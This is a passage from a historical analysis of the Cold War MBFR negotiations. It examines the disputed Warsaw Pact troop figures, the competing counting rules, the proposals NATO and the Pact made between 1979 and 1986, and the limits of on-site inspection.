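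| Total | 987,300 | 1,162,000 | 174,700 |

The Western column comes from John Keliher's 1980 history of the talks, as given in Bowman's *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (1985). Some chronologies instead give 815,000 ground troops for the Eastern count, and 956,000 ground and 224,000 air personnel for the Western one. The table's figures have better support because a State Department history gives both parts of the Eastern declaration, their sum, and the same difference of 174,700 from NATO's estimate. The 815,000 figure does not fit that sum and is probably a copying error.

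The Western numbers vary because the West gave no new total for the Pact's ground troops when it replied in December 1976. It said only that its estimate had risen from 925,000 by somewhat more than 14,000. Later writers had to find the total elsewhere, and Western agencies kept revising it. The CIA's *Soviet Conventional Forces and the Military Balance in Europe*, a briefing from August 1976, put it at 950,000. The pairing of 956,000 and 224,000 may come from a later estimate that counted more air-defence troops as air personnel.

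Accounts of the talks contain two different figures of about 150,000. The first is the imbalance between the alliances. In October 1975, according to Hansard, the British defence secretary, Roy Mason, told Parliament that the Pact had about 150,000 more ground troops in Central Europe than NATO's 780,000. The second is the data gap of 157,000, which is the difference between the Western and Eastern counts of the Pact's armies. The two figures are close because the Eastern count put the Pact almost level with NATO, so accepting it would have meant accepting that the imbalance hardly existed.

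### The required cut

Under a common ceiling, the required cut equals the baseline minus the ceiling. Both sides used the same ceiling of 700,000, so the difference between their baselines produced an equal difference in the required cut.

| Ground troops | Baseline | Cut to reach 700,000 | Share of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, Eastern count | 805,000 | 105,000 | 13 per cent |
| Warsaw Pact, Western estimate | 962,000 | 262,000 | 27 per cent |
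| NATO, with French troops | 791,000 | 91,000 | 12 per cent |

(Brady gives NATO's cut as 91,000, which implies the baseline of 791,000.)

On the Eastern count, the common ceiling would have required the two alliances to cut similar numbers of men and similar shares of their forces, which was close to the equal percentage cuts that the East had wanted since 1973. The Pact would even have given up fewer ground troops than under the original Soviet plan, which would have cut 17 per cent of its 805,000, or 137,000. The Western estimate of Pact ground troops was 157,000 higher, a difference larger than the whole East German army. On that estimate, the Pact would have had to remove two and a half times as many men as on its own count.

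The combined ceiling of 900,000 ground and air personnel gave much the same result. The Pact would have had to remove 87,300 people on its own figures and 262,000 on the West's.

A treaty based on the Eastern figures would have required the Pact to withdraw 105,000 men. If the Western estimate was right, an honest withdrawal of that size would have left 857,000, or 157,000 above the ceiling. NATO would then have had to accuse the Pact of a violation as soon as the reductions ended, or accept a count it did not believe. A treaty based on the Western estimate would have required a cut of 262,000. If the Eastern figures were right, that would have left the Pact with only 543,000 men, far fewer than NATO.

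Splitting the difference would not have helped either, because agreeing on a baseline would not have changed the actual number of soldiers. From a baseline of 883,500, halfway between the two counts, the Pact would have had to cut 183,500 men to reach the 700,000 ceiling. That cut would have left it with about 622,000 men if the Eastern count was correct, or about 779,000 if the Western count was.

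### Whether estimating error could cover the gap

The CIA and DIA's 1973 estimate gave margins of error for ground and air forces together, 10 per cent for Soviet forces and 15 per cent for East European ones. If these margins are applied to ground troops alone, the Eastern figure of 805,000 falls just outside the range, but comparing the combined totals is fairer because the margins were meant for them.

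Ten per cent of the 520,000 Soviet personnel is 52,000, and 15 per cent of the 609,000 East Europeans is about 91,000. If both figures were too high by these margins, the true total could have been as low as about 986,000, or 143,000 below the 1973 estimate. The East declared 987,300 in 1976, just inside the range.

By then, however, the Western estimate had risen to 1,162,000. The same proportional margin would be about 148,000, which is less than the gap of 174,700. Even that margin assumes that the analysts erred by the maximum amount, in the same direction, for every army. Honest error of that size could have produced most of the gap, and a modest difference in definitions could have produced the rest.

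### Four years of exchanges

The East did not at first explain how it had counted. At an informal session on 29 June 1976, the chief Soviet delegate, Oleg Khlestov, refused to answer questions about the new data until the West presented comparable figures for NATO. When Kissinger asked Gromyko in New York that September whether they could begin discussing the basis of the Eastern figures, Gromyko's deputy, Georgiy Korniyenko, replied, "Not before your figures."

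NATO was slow to produce its figures partly because France refused to let the allies include its troops. Kissinger told Gromyko that the West was looking for a number that left the French out but still prevented NATO from using them to evade the overall limit. He promised the figures for October. The American representative, Stanley Resor, presented them on 15 December. They showed 731,000 ground troops, and 921,000 ground and air personnel combined, as of 1 January 1976. The ground figure was about 14,000 higher than the comparable figure from the start of the talks, an increase Resor attributed to more precise compilation.

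Khlestov immediately asked about the French. He pointed out that earlier Western figures had not been limited to the countries taking part, and said that at first sight the new data did not match Eastern estimates of NATO's strength. He had a point, since 731,000 was about 60,000 below the 791,000 implied by Brady's figures. Starting from the lower number, NATO would have had to cut only 31,000 men to reach 700,000.

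Resor told the full session on 16 December that the West believed there was "some rational explanation" for the disagreement over the Pact's strength, and he proposed a joint effort to find it. He said the West had counted all active-duty ground and air force personnel and left out naval personnel, reservists, civilians and other uniformed armed organisations. It now needed to know what the East had counted. Well into the summer of 1977, delegates were still arguing over the data and how to organise it.

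In March 1978 the two sides exchanged disaggregated data. According to Brady, the data showed that the discrepancy was greatest in the Soviet and Polish forces. Bowman, drawing on a 1983 congressional report, attributes about 80,000 men of the gap to the Polish forces and about 50,000 to the Soviet ones, the equivalent of more than four divisions. The rest of the gap lay in the East German and Czechoslovak forces. Bowman thought this remainder could come from differing definitions or fall within a reasonable range of error in Western intelligence.

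Estimating error within the margins stated in 1973 could have accounted for the whole Soviet gap of 50,000, but only part of the Polish gap of 80,000. The American estimate of January 1983 put Polish ground and air personnel at 326,000, and 15 per cent of that is about 49,000. For the Soviet forces, 10 per cent of the estimated 545,000 is 54,500. This comparison is rough because it applies margins from 1973 to an estimate for 1983.

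In June 1978, three months after this exchange, the East accepted the common ceiling on condition that the West accept the Eastern data. This looked like a large concession after almost five years of resistance, but under those data the ceiling required a cut of only 105,000 troops.

In February 1980 the East proposed that each side update the figures for its own forces, arguing that the 1976 data were too old. Both sides did so in June, and the difference in ground troops was again about 150,000. A simple mistake in the first set would probably not have recurred in the second, so the gap more likely had a systematic cause, such as a difference in definitions, an estimating method that always produced too many men, or a falsehood that the East repeated.

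### Counting uniforms or counting functions

Brady thought different counting rules might explain the gap. The West counted everyone in army uniform as ground personnel. The East counted everyone doing work that normally belonged to ground forces. These rules gave different results wherever countries assigned the same work to different services. In air defence, for example, the same sort of missile battery could belong to the army in one country and the air force in another. At the end of 1975 Khlestov was already complaining that the West would not agree to assign similar types of force to the same service.

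American analysts had some sympathy with this view. In their 1973 memorandum, the CIA and DIA had warned that a division by uniform might be unacceptable to the Pact's negotiators. They thought categories based on function would be easier for both sides to understand and would rest on better intelligence. But the allies were not used to those categories, and nobody had yet worked out how NATO's own forces would look under them or what the ratio between the alliances would be.

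However, a counting rule could explain the whole discrepancy only if it left some people out, because assigning men to one service or the other does not change the combined total. In 1973 the Americans had counted 41,600 Polish and Czechoslovak air-defence soldiers as ground troops. If the East had counted the same men as air personnel, its ground figure would have been lower than the West's and its air figure higher. Its air figure was actually 17,700 lower than the West's.

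The East had begun arguing for exclusions in the spring of 1976. Its negotiators had earlier seemed to agree with the West that the talks should cover all active-duty military personnel except the navies, and had argued mainly about the line between ground and air forces. Then they withdrew their draft definition. That May, a member of the National Security Council staff reported to Kissinger that the East now wanted to count only combat and combat-related forces. It argued that the Pact should be able to leave out soldiers doing work that civilians did in NATO countries, as well as military personnel in schools, clubs and institutes.

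Some of this was reasonable. If a soldier drives a supply lorry in Poland and a civilian employee drives one in West Germany, counting only soldiers shows an imbalance even though both armies have the same number of lorry drivers. The CIA total included sizeable support bodies such as schools, depots and construction units, along with small ones such as bands and officers' clubs.

The East also argued that West Germany's standby reserve was really an active force, and that the talks should either cover it or let the Pact leave out a force of similar size. This argument was harder to defend as a definition, because leaving out Polish or Soviet soldiers to offset German reservists is a form of compensation. It would make the declared total unusable as a count, since nobody could check it against the number of people in any particular set of units.

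The exclusions fit the Polish gap better than the Soviet one. According to Bowman, the Pact said that the 80,000 disputed Poles did not belong among active combat forces. American analysts placed 135,000 Polish ground troops outside the divisions in 1983, enough to allow for an exclusion of that size. But they also placed 55 per cent of the Czechoslovak army outside its divisions, compared with 58 per cent of the Polish army, and the Czechoslovak discrepancy was small. A rule that excluded support troops in general should have produced a large gap in Czechoslovakia too. The Polish gap therefore seems to come from troops that only Poland had or that only Poland left out.

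Exclusions could account for less of the Soviet discrepancy than of the Polish one. The Soviet forces in the reduction area had little of the overhead of a national army, though a narrow definition might still exclude their rear services and training units. The East had not explained where the missing 50,000 Soviet troops were, and this worried Western governments more than the Polish gap did.

### Three other explanations

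American officials suspected from the start that the East was deliberately understating its numbers. The May 1976 memorandum to Kissinger concluded that the Soviets were "maneuvering to reduce or eliminate the disparity" and predicted that they would present data based on new counting rules. They did so a month later, and their total came within a few thousand of NATO's. This near-match is the strongest evidence of deliberate understatement, because the East had claimed rough parity since 1973 and changed its definitions shortly before producing figures that showed it. The East also had a motive. According to the historian Christoph Bluth, who worked from archives opened later, it sought to preserve its military advantages while constraining West Germany.

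But choosing a favourable definition does not prove that the East invented numbers. The same memorandum describes the Pact's negotiators that spring as showing "a good deal of confusion and uncertainty about the whole process", which suggests that they had not yet settled what to count. The gap's persistence in 1980 does not help to show which explanation is right, because a government that had excluded certain troops in 1976 and one that had lied would both have had reason to repeat themselves.

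The East also argued in 1976 that its units were not fully manned, and Western intelligence partly agreed. According to the CIA briefing of that August, none of the Pact's divisions in Central Europe was at war strength. The Soviet divisions were close to it and could be ready within hours, while all the East European ones needed reservists and would take several days. The two sides therefore disagreed about how far below full strength the divisions were.

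The Soviet divisions would have had to be far short of men to explain the whole discrepancy. The American estimate for January 1983 gave them 280,500 men, or 85 to 90 per cent of their wartime strength. With 50,000 fewer, they would have been at only 70 to 74 per cent. A division missing more than a quarter of its men could hardly have been ready for war in a few hours, so the CIA would have misjudged Soviet readiness as well as Soviet numbers. A smaller shortfall is easier to believe, but it would explain only part of the discrepancy. At 80 per cent, the divisions would have had 249,000 to 264,000 men, which would account for about 16,000 to 31,000 of the missing 50,000.

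Western analysts could also have overestimated troops outside the divisions, where they admitted they might have counted some men twice. Even inside the Soviet divisions, their estimate for 1983 removed 11,800 men they had previously assumed, almost a quarter of the disputed 50,000. Their method could therefore overcount, as the East alleged. But the correction did not narrow the gap, because they added more men elsewhere than they removed.

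No single explanation fits both the Polish and the Soviet figures well. Much of the Polish gap probably comes from a difference in definitions, since the Pact said it was leaving those men out. The Soviet gap could plausibly have come from a combination of undermanned divisions and Western overcounting, or from the Pact understating its numbers, but it was impossible to tell which from the national totals exchanged in Vienna.

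### The disclosure problem

The West responded by asking the East to provide figures for each division and to discuss at length how each side had produced its totals. If the two counts agreed for 20 Soviet divisions and differed for seven, negotiators would at least know which divisions to examine.

The same figures had military value because Western analysts could not see how many men a division had. In 1972 the CIA estimated that a motorised rifle division had 10,500 posts. If the East had declared 9,000 men in such a division, NATO could have worked out that it was 86 per cent full. A figure of 7,500 would have meant that it was 71 per cent full and needed reinforcements before it could fight properly. By repeating this calculation for every division in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, NATO could have learned which units could attack with little warning and which would first have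 to wait for reservists.

Eastern delegates made this objection openly, according to *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*, a January 1986 Christian Science Monitor article by Jonathan Dean, deputy head and then head of the American delegation between 1973 and 1981. The delegates said that manning levels for the Soviet divisions in East Germany would reveal how ready those forces were, and that the West had not yet shown enough interest in actual reductions to justify such a disclosure. Dean blamed the difficulty mainly on the Pact governments' belief that secrecy about their troops gave them an advantage over open Western societies. But he also thought that the Soviet divisions might be less fully manned than Western intelligence supposed. If so, he argued, both sides would benefit from the West knowing it.

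The Soviet general staff may have seen less benefit in releasing detailed figures. If its best divisions were undermanned, figures that proved the Eastern count correct might also have revealed that weakness. Figures that showed those divisions at full strength would have supported the Western count.

According to Brady, the East also objected that the West could not promise that the next level of detail would settle the dispute. If it did not, the East would have given up military secrets for nothing and would presumably face a request for regimental figures. Eastern delegates said that the West was using the data issue to extract information about the structure of the Pact's forces.

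This objection had some basis, because the West asked for figures on divisions, but about half of the Pact's ground troops served outside them. Divisional data could have helped explain the Soviet discrepancy, as the manning of Soviet divisions was one of its possible causes, but would probably have done little to explain the Polish one. By the American estimate, all the Polish divisions together had 99,000 men, so the 80,000 disputed Poles could not have come mostly from them. Resolving the Polish discrepancy would have required lists of schools, depots and support units, and an agreement on which of them to count.

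Secrecy also constrained the West. In principle it could have shown the East its unit-by-unit estimates of Eastern forces and invited corrections. That would have shown the Soviet general staff which units Western intelligence understood well and which it did not, and might have exposed the agents and documents behind the figures. In 1973 the CIA and DIA had prepared detailed arguments for their new air force totals "without disclosure of sensitive information", but a figure for a particular regiment would have been much harder to justify in this way.

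### Whether a treaty needed agreed figures

The East replied more generally that the two sides could reduce their forces without agreeing on data. It argued that parity already existed, so both alliances would start from about the same level, make similar cuts and finish at the same ceiling. Bowman reports that the East considered the discrepancy an artificial issue that the West was using to postpone serious discussion of reductions.

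This is partly right, because a ceiling limits how many troops a party has at the end, whatever it had at the beginning. If NATO had been able to count the soldiers who remained, it could have let the Pact withdraw any number and then checked whether more than 700,000 were left.

NATO could not count Warsaw Pact troops with any confidence, so the West wanted an agreed starting figure from which it could subtract the withdrawals it had observed to reach a remaining total that both sides accepted. Without one, the dispute over the starting figure would reappear as a dispute over compliance. The West also needed the data to set the size of the cuts and the separate limits on American and Soviet forces.

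The Eastern argument also assumed that the alliances were already equal. If they were, the exact starting figures did not matter much, but the West denied it, and the data were supposed to settle the question.

The East acted as though the figures mattered. Brezhnev had asked for an understanding on them, and the East tied both its acceptance of the common ceiling in 1978 and its proposal for a collective freeze in 1980 to its own data. It objected to further discussion of the figures but still wanted a treaty based on its own figures.

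The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. The Nixon administration had used the talks as a reason not to withdraw American troops unilaterally, and an unfinished negotiation served that purpose as well as a successful one. The West took six months to answer the Eastern declaration of June 1976. While the dispute over numbers remained unresolved, NATO governments also did not have to decide who would make the later cuts. This does not prove that the West raised the issue in order to stall, and its demand followed directly from its proposal for a fixed ceiling.

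NATO would not withdraw any troops until the two sides agreed on troop figures, and the East would not release more figures until it saw that NATO was willing to withdraw troops. In December 1985, NATO offered to make a small first cut without agreed figures. A month later, Dean put the gap between the two sides' figures for ground troops at about 180,000, more than when the East first presented its figures.

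## Proposals to cut troops before the figures were agreed, 1979–1986

NATO took six years to arrive at the offer of December 1985, and it did not move steadily towards it. Its proposals in those years differed mainly in what the two sides had to agree about Eastern troop numbers before withdrawals began. They also differed in how much inspection NATO wanted, since it needed more inspection when it could rely less on agreed figures.

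### The offer of December 1979

On 20 December 1979 the West proposed that the United States withdraw 13,000 ground troops and that the Soviet Union withdraw 30,000, in three divisions. According to Brady, the two sides would first have to agree on the number of American and Soviet ground troops in the reduction area, but could leave the Polish, Czechoslovak and East German figures for later. All eleven states whose forces were subject to reduction would promise to enter a second phase, help settle the rest of the data dispute, and then reduce to the common ceiling.

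This offer set aside the Polish discrepancy, the largest part of the gap, but not the Soviet one. *Logistics Implications of Maneuver Warfare* (Nauta, 1988) puts Soviet ground troops in 1980 at 475,000 by the Western estimate and 423,000 by the Eastern. The offer would have withdrawn 30,000 of them and limited the number who stayed, to 445,000 on the Western count or 393,000 on the Eastern, so negotiators would still have had to settle the difference of 52,000.

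The offer postponed any cut in weapons. In April 1978 the West had already stopped demanding the withdrawal of a particular Soviet tank army and said it would accept the withdrawal of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks from any five divisions. By the end of 1979, NATO had decided to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads unilaterally while it prepared to deploy new missiles. Those warheads had been the main thing it offered in exchange for the Soviet tanks, and Bowman concludes that the decision left the West with nothing to bargain with over weapons.

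In place of cuts in weapons, the West presented a package of seven associated measures. (The East had insisted on this name in 1973 because it did not want the word "verification" in the title of the talks.) Each side would:

- give notice before its troops left their garrisons in large activities
- invite observers to those activities
- give notice before moving ground troops into the area
- accept inspections, which the West wanted to set at 18 a year
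- send troops in and out through declared points where the other side had observers
- exchange information on its forces
- leave the other side's satellites and other national means of monitoring alone

The West wanted the first two measures to apply across Europe, including a large part of the western Soviet Union. Eastern delegates answered that the preparatory talks had already settled which territory the negotiations covered.

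The East also called the Western offer a step backwards, because it reduced the first American withdrawal from 29,000 men to 13,000 and left out weapons. In July 1980 the East proposed that the Soviet Union withdraw 20,000 men rather than 30,000. Brezhnev had announced in October 1979 that up to 20,000 Soviet soldiers would leave East Germany within a year, and Moscow said they had since gone. The East counted the two withdrawals together, as 40,000 Soviet soldiers in exchange for 13,000 Americans. It wanted the American withdrawal to include a brigade, and it wanted every state to commit in advance to a second-phase cut roughly in proportion to its forces, which meant about 45,000 men for West Germany.

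The Eastern governments offered no new breakdown of their numbers before the first cut, but they made one concession on checking it. In 1973 they had said that satellites were enough and that inspection was an excuse for spying. Now they said they could accept "special procedures" to guarantee that withdrawn troops would not return. The West replied in October 1980 that it would discuss the size of the Soviet cut once the two sides had agreed on data and associated measures.

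### The Western draft treaty of July 1982

The Reagan administration went back to asking for all the figures. The White House's *United States Policy on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* (1982), a presidential directive of 16 April, called for a single treaty that would bind all participants to the common ceiling from the start. Both sides would have to agree on current data and counting criteria before anyone signed. The directive also asked officials for advice on a West German proposal to change NATO's approach to data and verification, so Bonn was already looking for a way to end the dispute.

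NATO's Secretary General, Joseph Luns, circulated the draft treaty to allied governments in June 1982, and the West presented it in Vienna on 8 July (Luns 1982, *MBFR*). An annex has a row of dots in place of the number of ground troops on the Eastern side "at the time of signature". It also leaves blanks for the Western total, the American and Soviet contingents, and every limit that depended on these numbers. Even the ceilings of 700,000 and 900,000 are in square brackets, because the allies meant to make them precise only after resolving the data question.

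The draft treaty also included the West's counting rule, under which the ceilings covered all full-time, active-duty members of the ground and air forces and nobody else. The West had counted this way since the talks began, and the East had argued for exclusions since 1976.

The cuts would take about seven years. In the first year, the United States would withdraw 13,000 men and the Soviet Union three divisions with 30,000. Three later stages would begin two, four and six years after the treaty entered into force. Each side would remove a third of its remaining excess in the second stage, half of what was then left in the third, and the rest in the last, which makes the three later stages equal. With the figures for 1976 in the blanks, they come to the following:

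| Ground troops to remove | First stage | Each later stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, Western estimate | 30,000 | 77,300 | 262,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, Eastern count | 30,000 | 25,000 | 105,000 |
| NATO, with French troops | 13,000 | 26,000 | 91,000 |

The later stages would have required almost equal cuts from both alliances by the Eastern count, but by the Western estimate the Pact would have had to remove three times as many men as NATO in each one.

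Each stage after the first could begin only when both sides were satisfied with the checks on the previous one, including the number of soldiers still in the area. If a joint commission could not quickly settle a complaint, either side could suspend its reductions. These rules protected NATO against a false baseline even after the treaty was signed, but they also meant that reductions could stop because Western analysts did not believe an Eastern government's honest figures.

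### The Eastern draft of June 1983

In early 1983 the Eastern governments proposed three steps: a small American and Soviet withdrawal as an example to the others, a freeze on all forces, and then reductions to parity. Bowman puts the first withdrawal at 13,000 American and 20,000 Soviet troops, who would leave within a year in whole units with their weapons. This withdrawal would take place outside any formal treaty, and a political promise not to increase forces would follow it.

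On 23 June the East presented a draft treaty for the last step. Each alliance would reduce its forces within three years to 700,000 ground and 200,000 air personnel. The two sides would not have to agree on how many soldiers either had at the start, only undertake to be at the ceiling by the end.

The options paper that Hill sent to the White House that August called the draft's verification measures more intrusive than any the East had accepted before. They included some on-site inspection, permanent entry and exit points with observers, a continuing exchange of information and a permanent joint commission. But all except one would take effect only after the reductions were over. The exception was that the side making the cuts could choose to invite observers to watch the "most substantial contingents" leave. Inspections after the cuts would also be voluntary.

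The order mattered because observers who arrive after the cuts cannot tell how large an army used to be. If the Pact withdrew only the 105,000 men its own count required and announced it had reached the ceiling, the West would have to look for any excess through inspections that the Pact could refuse.

In October the East improved its offer. Its delegates now said they would provide the strength, nationality, designation and location of the largest contingents due to leave, according to *NSC Meeting on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR)* (Kimmitt, 1984), an overview for a National Security Council meeting. Observers could then count on seeing those withdrawals. The American delegation thought this might be a chance to introduce specific numbers, which the Soviets had resisted for years. NATO's negotiating group was less impressed by the draft as a whole, because it gave no assurance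 that the East would make the unequal cuts that parity required.

### Three American options

American officials had made their own private approach in mid-June 1983, telling the Soviets that they might be flexible about whether the two sides had to agree on data before the cuts. In return, the East would have to accept the entire Western verification package, large unequal reductions, and agreement on data later. Moscow replied in July that these preconditions would only prolong the deadlock, but that it could consider further verification measures as long as they did not become an end in themselves.

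NATO now had to answer the Eastern draft, and its members had other reasons for wanting a new proposal. West Germany was about to receive new American nuclear missiles and wanted to show its voters progress in arms control. Congress was again considering limits on American forces in Europe. Hill's paper gave the White House three possible replies, all with the same verification package, which both sides would have to accept before signing anything. They differed in when the two sides had to agree on troop data.

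The most cautious option was to keep requiring agreement on data before signature and to show flexibility on other matters, such as weapons. The paper called the Western position defensible and coherent. It warned that a quick partial agreement could encourage European parliaments to cut defence budgets. But holding firm would probably prolong the stalemate, and small moves elsewhere would give the East no reason to concede more on inspection. After ten years without a result, the talks might also stop being useful as an argument against unilateral American withdrawals.

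Alternatively, the two sides could sign a treaty first, inspect each other's forces, and make no cuts until they had agreed on the numbers. Random visits to Eastern units would supply evidence for the Western estimates, "though not absolute proof". The paper suggested that the prospect of visits might even lead the East to reduce its forces unilaterally until they matched its declared figures. On Western figures, the Pact would then have removed about 150,000 men before any American left, an excellent result for NATO and a good reason for Moscow to refuse. The paper expected the East to dismiss the idea at once as an intrusive way for the West to prove its own data, and the allies to see it as cosmetic.

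Morton Abramowitz, the American ambassador to the talks, favoured putting off agreement on data until after a first cut. Under his plan, the two sides would agree on the whole framework in advance, including inspections and the format for exchanging data. Then 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops would leave. A freeze would follow for a limited period, during which the two sides would have to agree on the numbers. Once they had agreed, both alliances would reduce to parity within three years. This would have been a visible change in the Western position, which the West could have used to press for Eastern concessions on inspection.

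The objection was that the United States might withdraw its 13,000 men and then fail to get agreement on the rest. The paper said it might be "politically impossible" to send them back, whereas Soviet troops could return by land. It also warned that if the first cut without agreed figures seemed to work, Congress and the allies would ask for another. West Germany, which was having trouble finding enough soldiers for the Bundeswehr, would be especially tempted to do so.

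These fears were more political than military, since 13,000 men were only about 6 per cent of the American ground troops in the area. The paper predicted that the Soviets would probably reject this plan too, because they would have to accept checks on their own force levels before any West German soldiers were cut.

The British and the West Germans each had a variant of the plan. Bonn wanted all the participants to promise, without a binding contract, not to increase their forces after the first American and Soviet withdrawals. Inspections would monitor the promise and, Bonn hoped, lead to agreement on the size of the forces. NATO would make no further cuts until that agreement was reached.

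London preferred to keep the existing rule but offered a compromise with a larger first cut of 25,000 American and 60,000 Soviet troops. It argued that a cut of this size would be worth having even if no others followed. The British would have used Western data to limit the number of American and Soviet troops who remained. With the 1980 Western estimate of 475,000 Soviet ground troops, the Soviet limit would have been 415,000. But if the Eastern count of 423,000 was correct, only 363,000 would have remained after the cut, and Moscow could legally have sent 52,000 men back.

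By January 1984 the administration had not yet chosen. The official Western position still required agreed data and a full verification package before signature. According to Kimmitt, the delegation in Vienna reported that the Germans, Dutch, Canadians and Nordic allies found the Americans and British too rigid. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had written to President Reagan to plead for an initiative along West German lines.

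### Counting fewer kinds of soldier, April 1984

NATO's next proposal changed which forces the two sides had to count but apparently kept the same order of steps. The Soviet Union had suspended the talks when the new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe. On 19 April 1984, soon after the talks resumed, the West offered to begin by exchanging figures for combat and direct support units only (Lellouche and Paolini, 1989, *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe*). A statement of 24 May (Reagan Library, 1984) describes these as the "most highly structured and visible forces", on which the two sides were already closest to agreement.

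The public statements do not explain how agreement on these units would lead to a ceiling on all other troops, but they suggest that NATO still required some agreed data before signing. When President Reagan announced the proposal, he said that without agreement on total forces there could be no agreement on the number to remove (Reagan Library, 1984). Jonathan Dean, the former head of the American delegation, later wrote in The Christian Science Monitor that the administration had pulled back that spring from a plan to settle the numbers by inspection after a first cut.

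The narrower count had two advantages. It postponed counting the depots, schools and rear services, where Western estimates were weakest and where most of the disputed Polish soldiers probably served. It also resembled the rule the East had argued for in 1976, which counted only combat and combat-related forces. It would have done less to resolve the Soviet discrepancy, part of which may have been inside the divisions. To settle that part, the East would still have had to reveal how fully it manned its best units, which it had refused to do since 1978.

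The Eastern governments did not take up the proposal, although it came close to their own earlier demand. The US president later complained, in a statement published by The American Presidency Project, that they had refused to discuss it in detail.

### The offer of December 1985

In February 1985 the East again proposed a small American and Soviet withdrawal followed by a freeze, without prior agreement on data. Britain and West Germany urged Washington to accept this framework, and NATO did so on 5 December. The announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) states that the West would no longer insist on agreeing Eastern troop levels before signature or, "for now", on settling every later step to parity at the outset.

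The United States would withdraw 5,000 ground troops, about one brigade, and the Soviet Union 11,500, about one division. Washington said these numbers reflected the ratio between the two forces in the area. The ratio of the cuts, 2.3 to one, is close to the ratio of the forces in Western figures for 1980, which were 475,000 Soviets and 210,000 Americans. Using the Eastern count of Soviet troops, the ratio of the forces would have been two to one. NATO had stopped asking the East to accept its estimate, but apparently still used it to set the size of the cut.

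After the withdrawals, both alliances would promise not to increase their forces for three years. Showing that a side had broken this promise would require a baseline figure, which NATO proposed to establish after the withdrawals. According to Lellouche and Paolini, a draft outline of January 1986 required each side to then supply figures down to the battalion, a unit of several hundred men. To check these figures, each side could carry out 30 inspections a year on the other's territory, up from the 18 the West had previously sought. Permanent posts would count troops as they rotated in and out. In a communiqué, the allies' foreign ministers said that these measures would "open the way to the establishment of reliable force levels" (NATO, 1985).

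The two sides therefore had to agree on how to count troops before the first soldier left, but they did not have to agree on the totals. If the figures then proved unacceptable, NATO would already have withdrawn 5,000 soldiers.

Some American critics thought even this conceded too much. The Heritage Foundation's *Setting Limits on Conventional Arms* (1986) called it perhaps the most damaging concession NATO had made in the talks. It argued that without agreement on the starting numbers, NATO had lost all hope of the unequal cuts it had entered the talks to get. It also pointed out that in 1973 NATO had asked for the withdrawal of a Soviet tank army of 68,000 men, and was now asking for 11,500, who could leave their equipment behind and did not have to come from combat units.

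### The Eastern reply of 1986

The first Soviet reaction was mixed. At a December press briefing, the Soviet delegate Mikhaylov found "constructive elements" in the offer but also "excessive monitoring measures", according to a summary by JPRS (1986), an American government translation service. On 15 January the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, publicly supported "reasonable" verification.

In its formal reply on 20 February, the East accepted a first cut of 11,500 Soviet troops and asked for one of 6,500 American troops, which left the two sides 1,500 men apart. They still disagreed widely on verification. The Eastern draft allowed for an exchange of information, but the East would not specify how its units were organised or where they were. It offered three or four permanent observation posts, but Soviet troops on regular rotation and reservists on exercises would not have had to pass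 through them. Observers would therefore have missed the main traffic in both directions and could not have told whether more soldiers were arriving than leaving.

American officials said the East had taken NATO's concession and given nothing for it. In a statement of 3 July (Reagan Library, 1986), Washington called the draft "woefully inadequate" and said it even retreated from some earlier Eastern positions. The Soviets answered that they could accept stricter checks only if the first stage also reduced weapons, but NATO would discuss weapons only in a later stage. Lellouche and Paolini treat this as the point when a preliminary agreement became impossible.

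The small size of the withdrawal probably made agreement harder. NATO knew the withdrawal was only symbolic and wanted the treaty mainly for its monitoring provisions. The Soviet general staff would have had to accept 30 inspections a year and list its battalions in exchange for the departure of 5,000 Americans. A larger Western cut might have persuaded the Soviets to give up more secrecy, but NATO would not risk one without knowing Eastern troop numbers. During 1986 both sides began to look to a different negotiation.

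### What inspectors could have counted

Dean thought the December offer was the right move and could have settled the data dispute. He wrote that NATO should send inspectors to Eastern units of its own choosing and compare what they found with the declared figures, instead of arguing about totals in the talks. Eastern inspectors would have the same rights in the West. He thought the West was demanding more and longer visits than it needed to check some specific Soviet units.

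The verification annex to Hill's paper was more cautious. It concluded that inspections would help confirm announced withdrawals and make small violations riskier. They could also provide information on parts of the army that American intelligence could observe poorly or not at all, such as some of the rear services. But even attempting a full headcount would require access so intrusive that the East would probably refuse it and NATO would not want to grant it in return.

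The annex placed more hope in the exchange of information. If the East declared the strength of each small unit every year, analysts would have specific statements to test and a baseline for challenges. Inspectors would need these declarations to compare with what they saw, and without their visits the declarations would only be more unverified Eastern figures.

If one side had given false figures for a tenth of its units, 30 random inspections would have had a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. With false figures for one unit in fifty, the chance would have been 45 per cent. False reporting would therefore have been hard to sustain on a large scale, but a small amount could have gone unnoticed for a year or more.

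Inspectors could have reached a falsely reported unit and still been unable to prove the report false. On the 1980 figures, the Western estimate of Soviet ground troops was about 12 per cent above the Eastern count. If the Western figure was right and the East had understated every unit equally, a battalion declared at 400 men would really have had about 449. With a tenth of them on leave, in hospital or away on courses, inspectors would have counted about 404 in barracks, almost exactly the declared number, so they would have needed to see the rosters as well.

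Sampling would have been better at testing whether the Soviet divisions were badly undermanned. A few thorough visits should have revealed a shortfall large enough to explain the whole Soviet discrepancy, provided that inspectors saw whole regiments. A single battalion might have been unusually full or nearly empty.

Dean and the government analysts therefore disagreed less than it seems. He wanted evidence about particular units, and the options paper accepted that random visits could supply it. The analysts doubted that anyone could combine the results of such visits into a troop total precise enough to enforce a ceiling. They concluded that the West would probably have to accept some uncertainty about strict compliance with any treaty limiting manpower. The options paper also cited the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty on underground nuclear tests as a reason not to sign complicated and untested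 verification measures before both sides understood exactly what the measures meant.

Inspection could have helped least with the Polish discrepancy. Inspectors could check a sample of the listed units, but that sample would never include a unit the list omitted. If they had come across a depot full of Polish soldiers, they could have counted the men there, but Poland maintained that such men did not belong in the total, so negotiators would still have had to agree on a counting rule.

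## From counting soldiers to counting weapons, 1986–1992

On 18 April 1986, two months after the East's reply in Vienna, Gorbachev proposed a much larger negotiation. In a speech in East Berlin, he called for cuts in land and tactical air forces from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, including the American and Canadian forces in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology* lists the numbers the Warsaw Pact added in June. Each alliance would remove 110,000 to 150,000 troops within two years, and by the early 1990s each would have cut about 500,000, a quarter of its forces.

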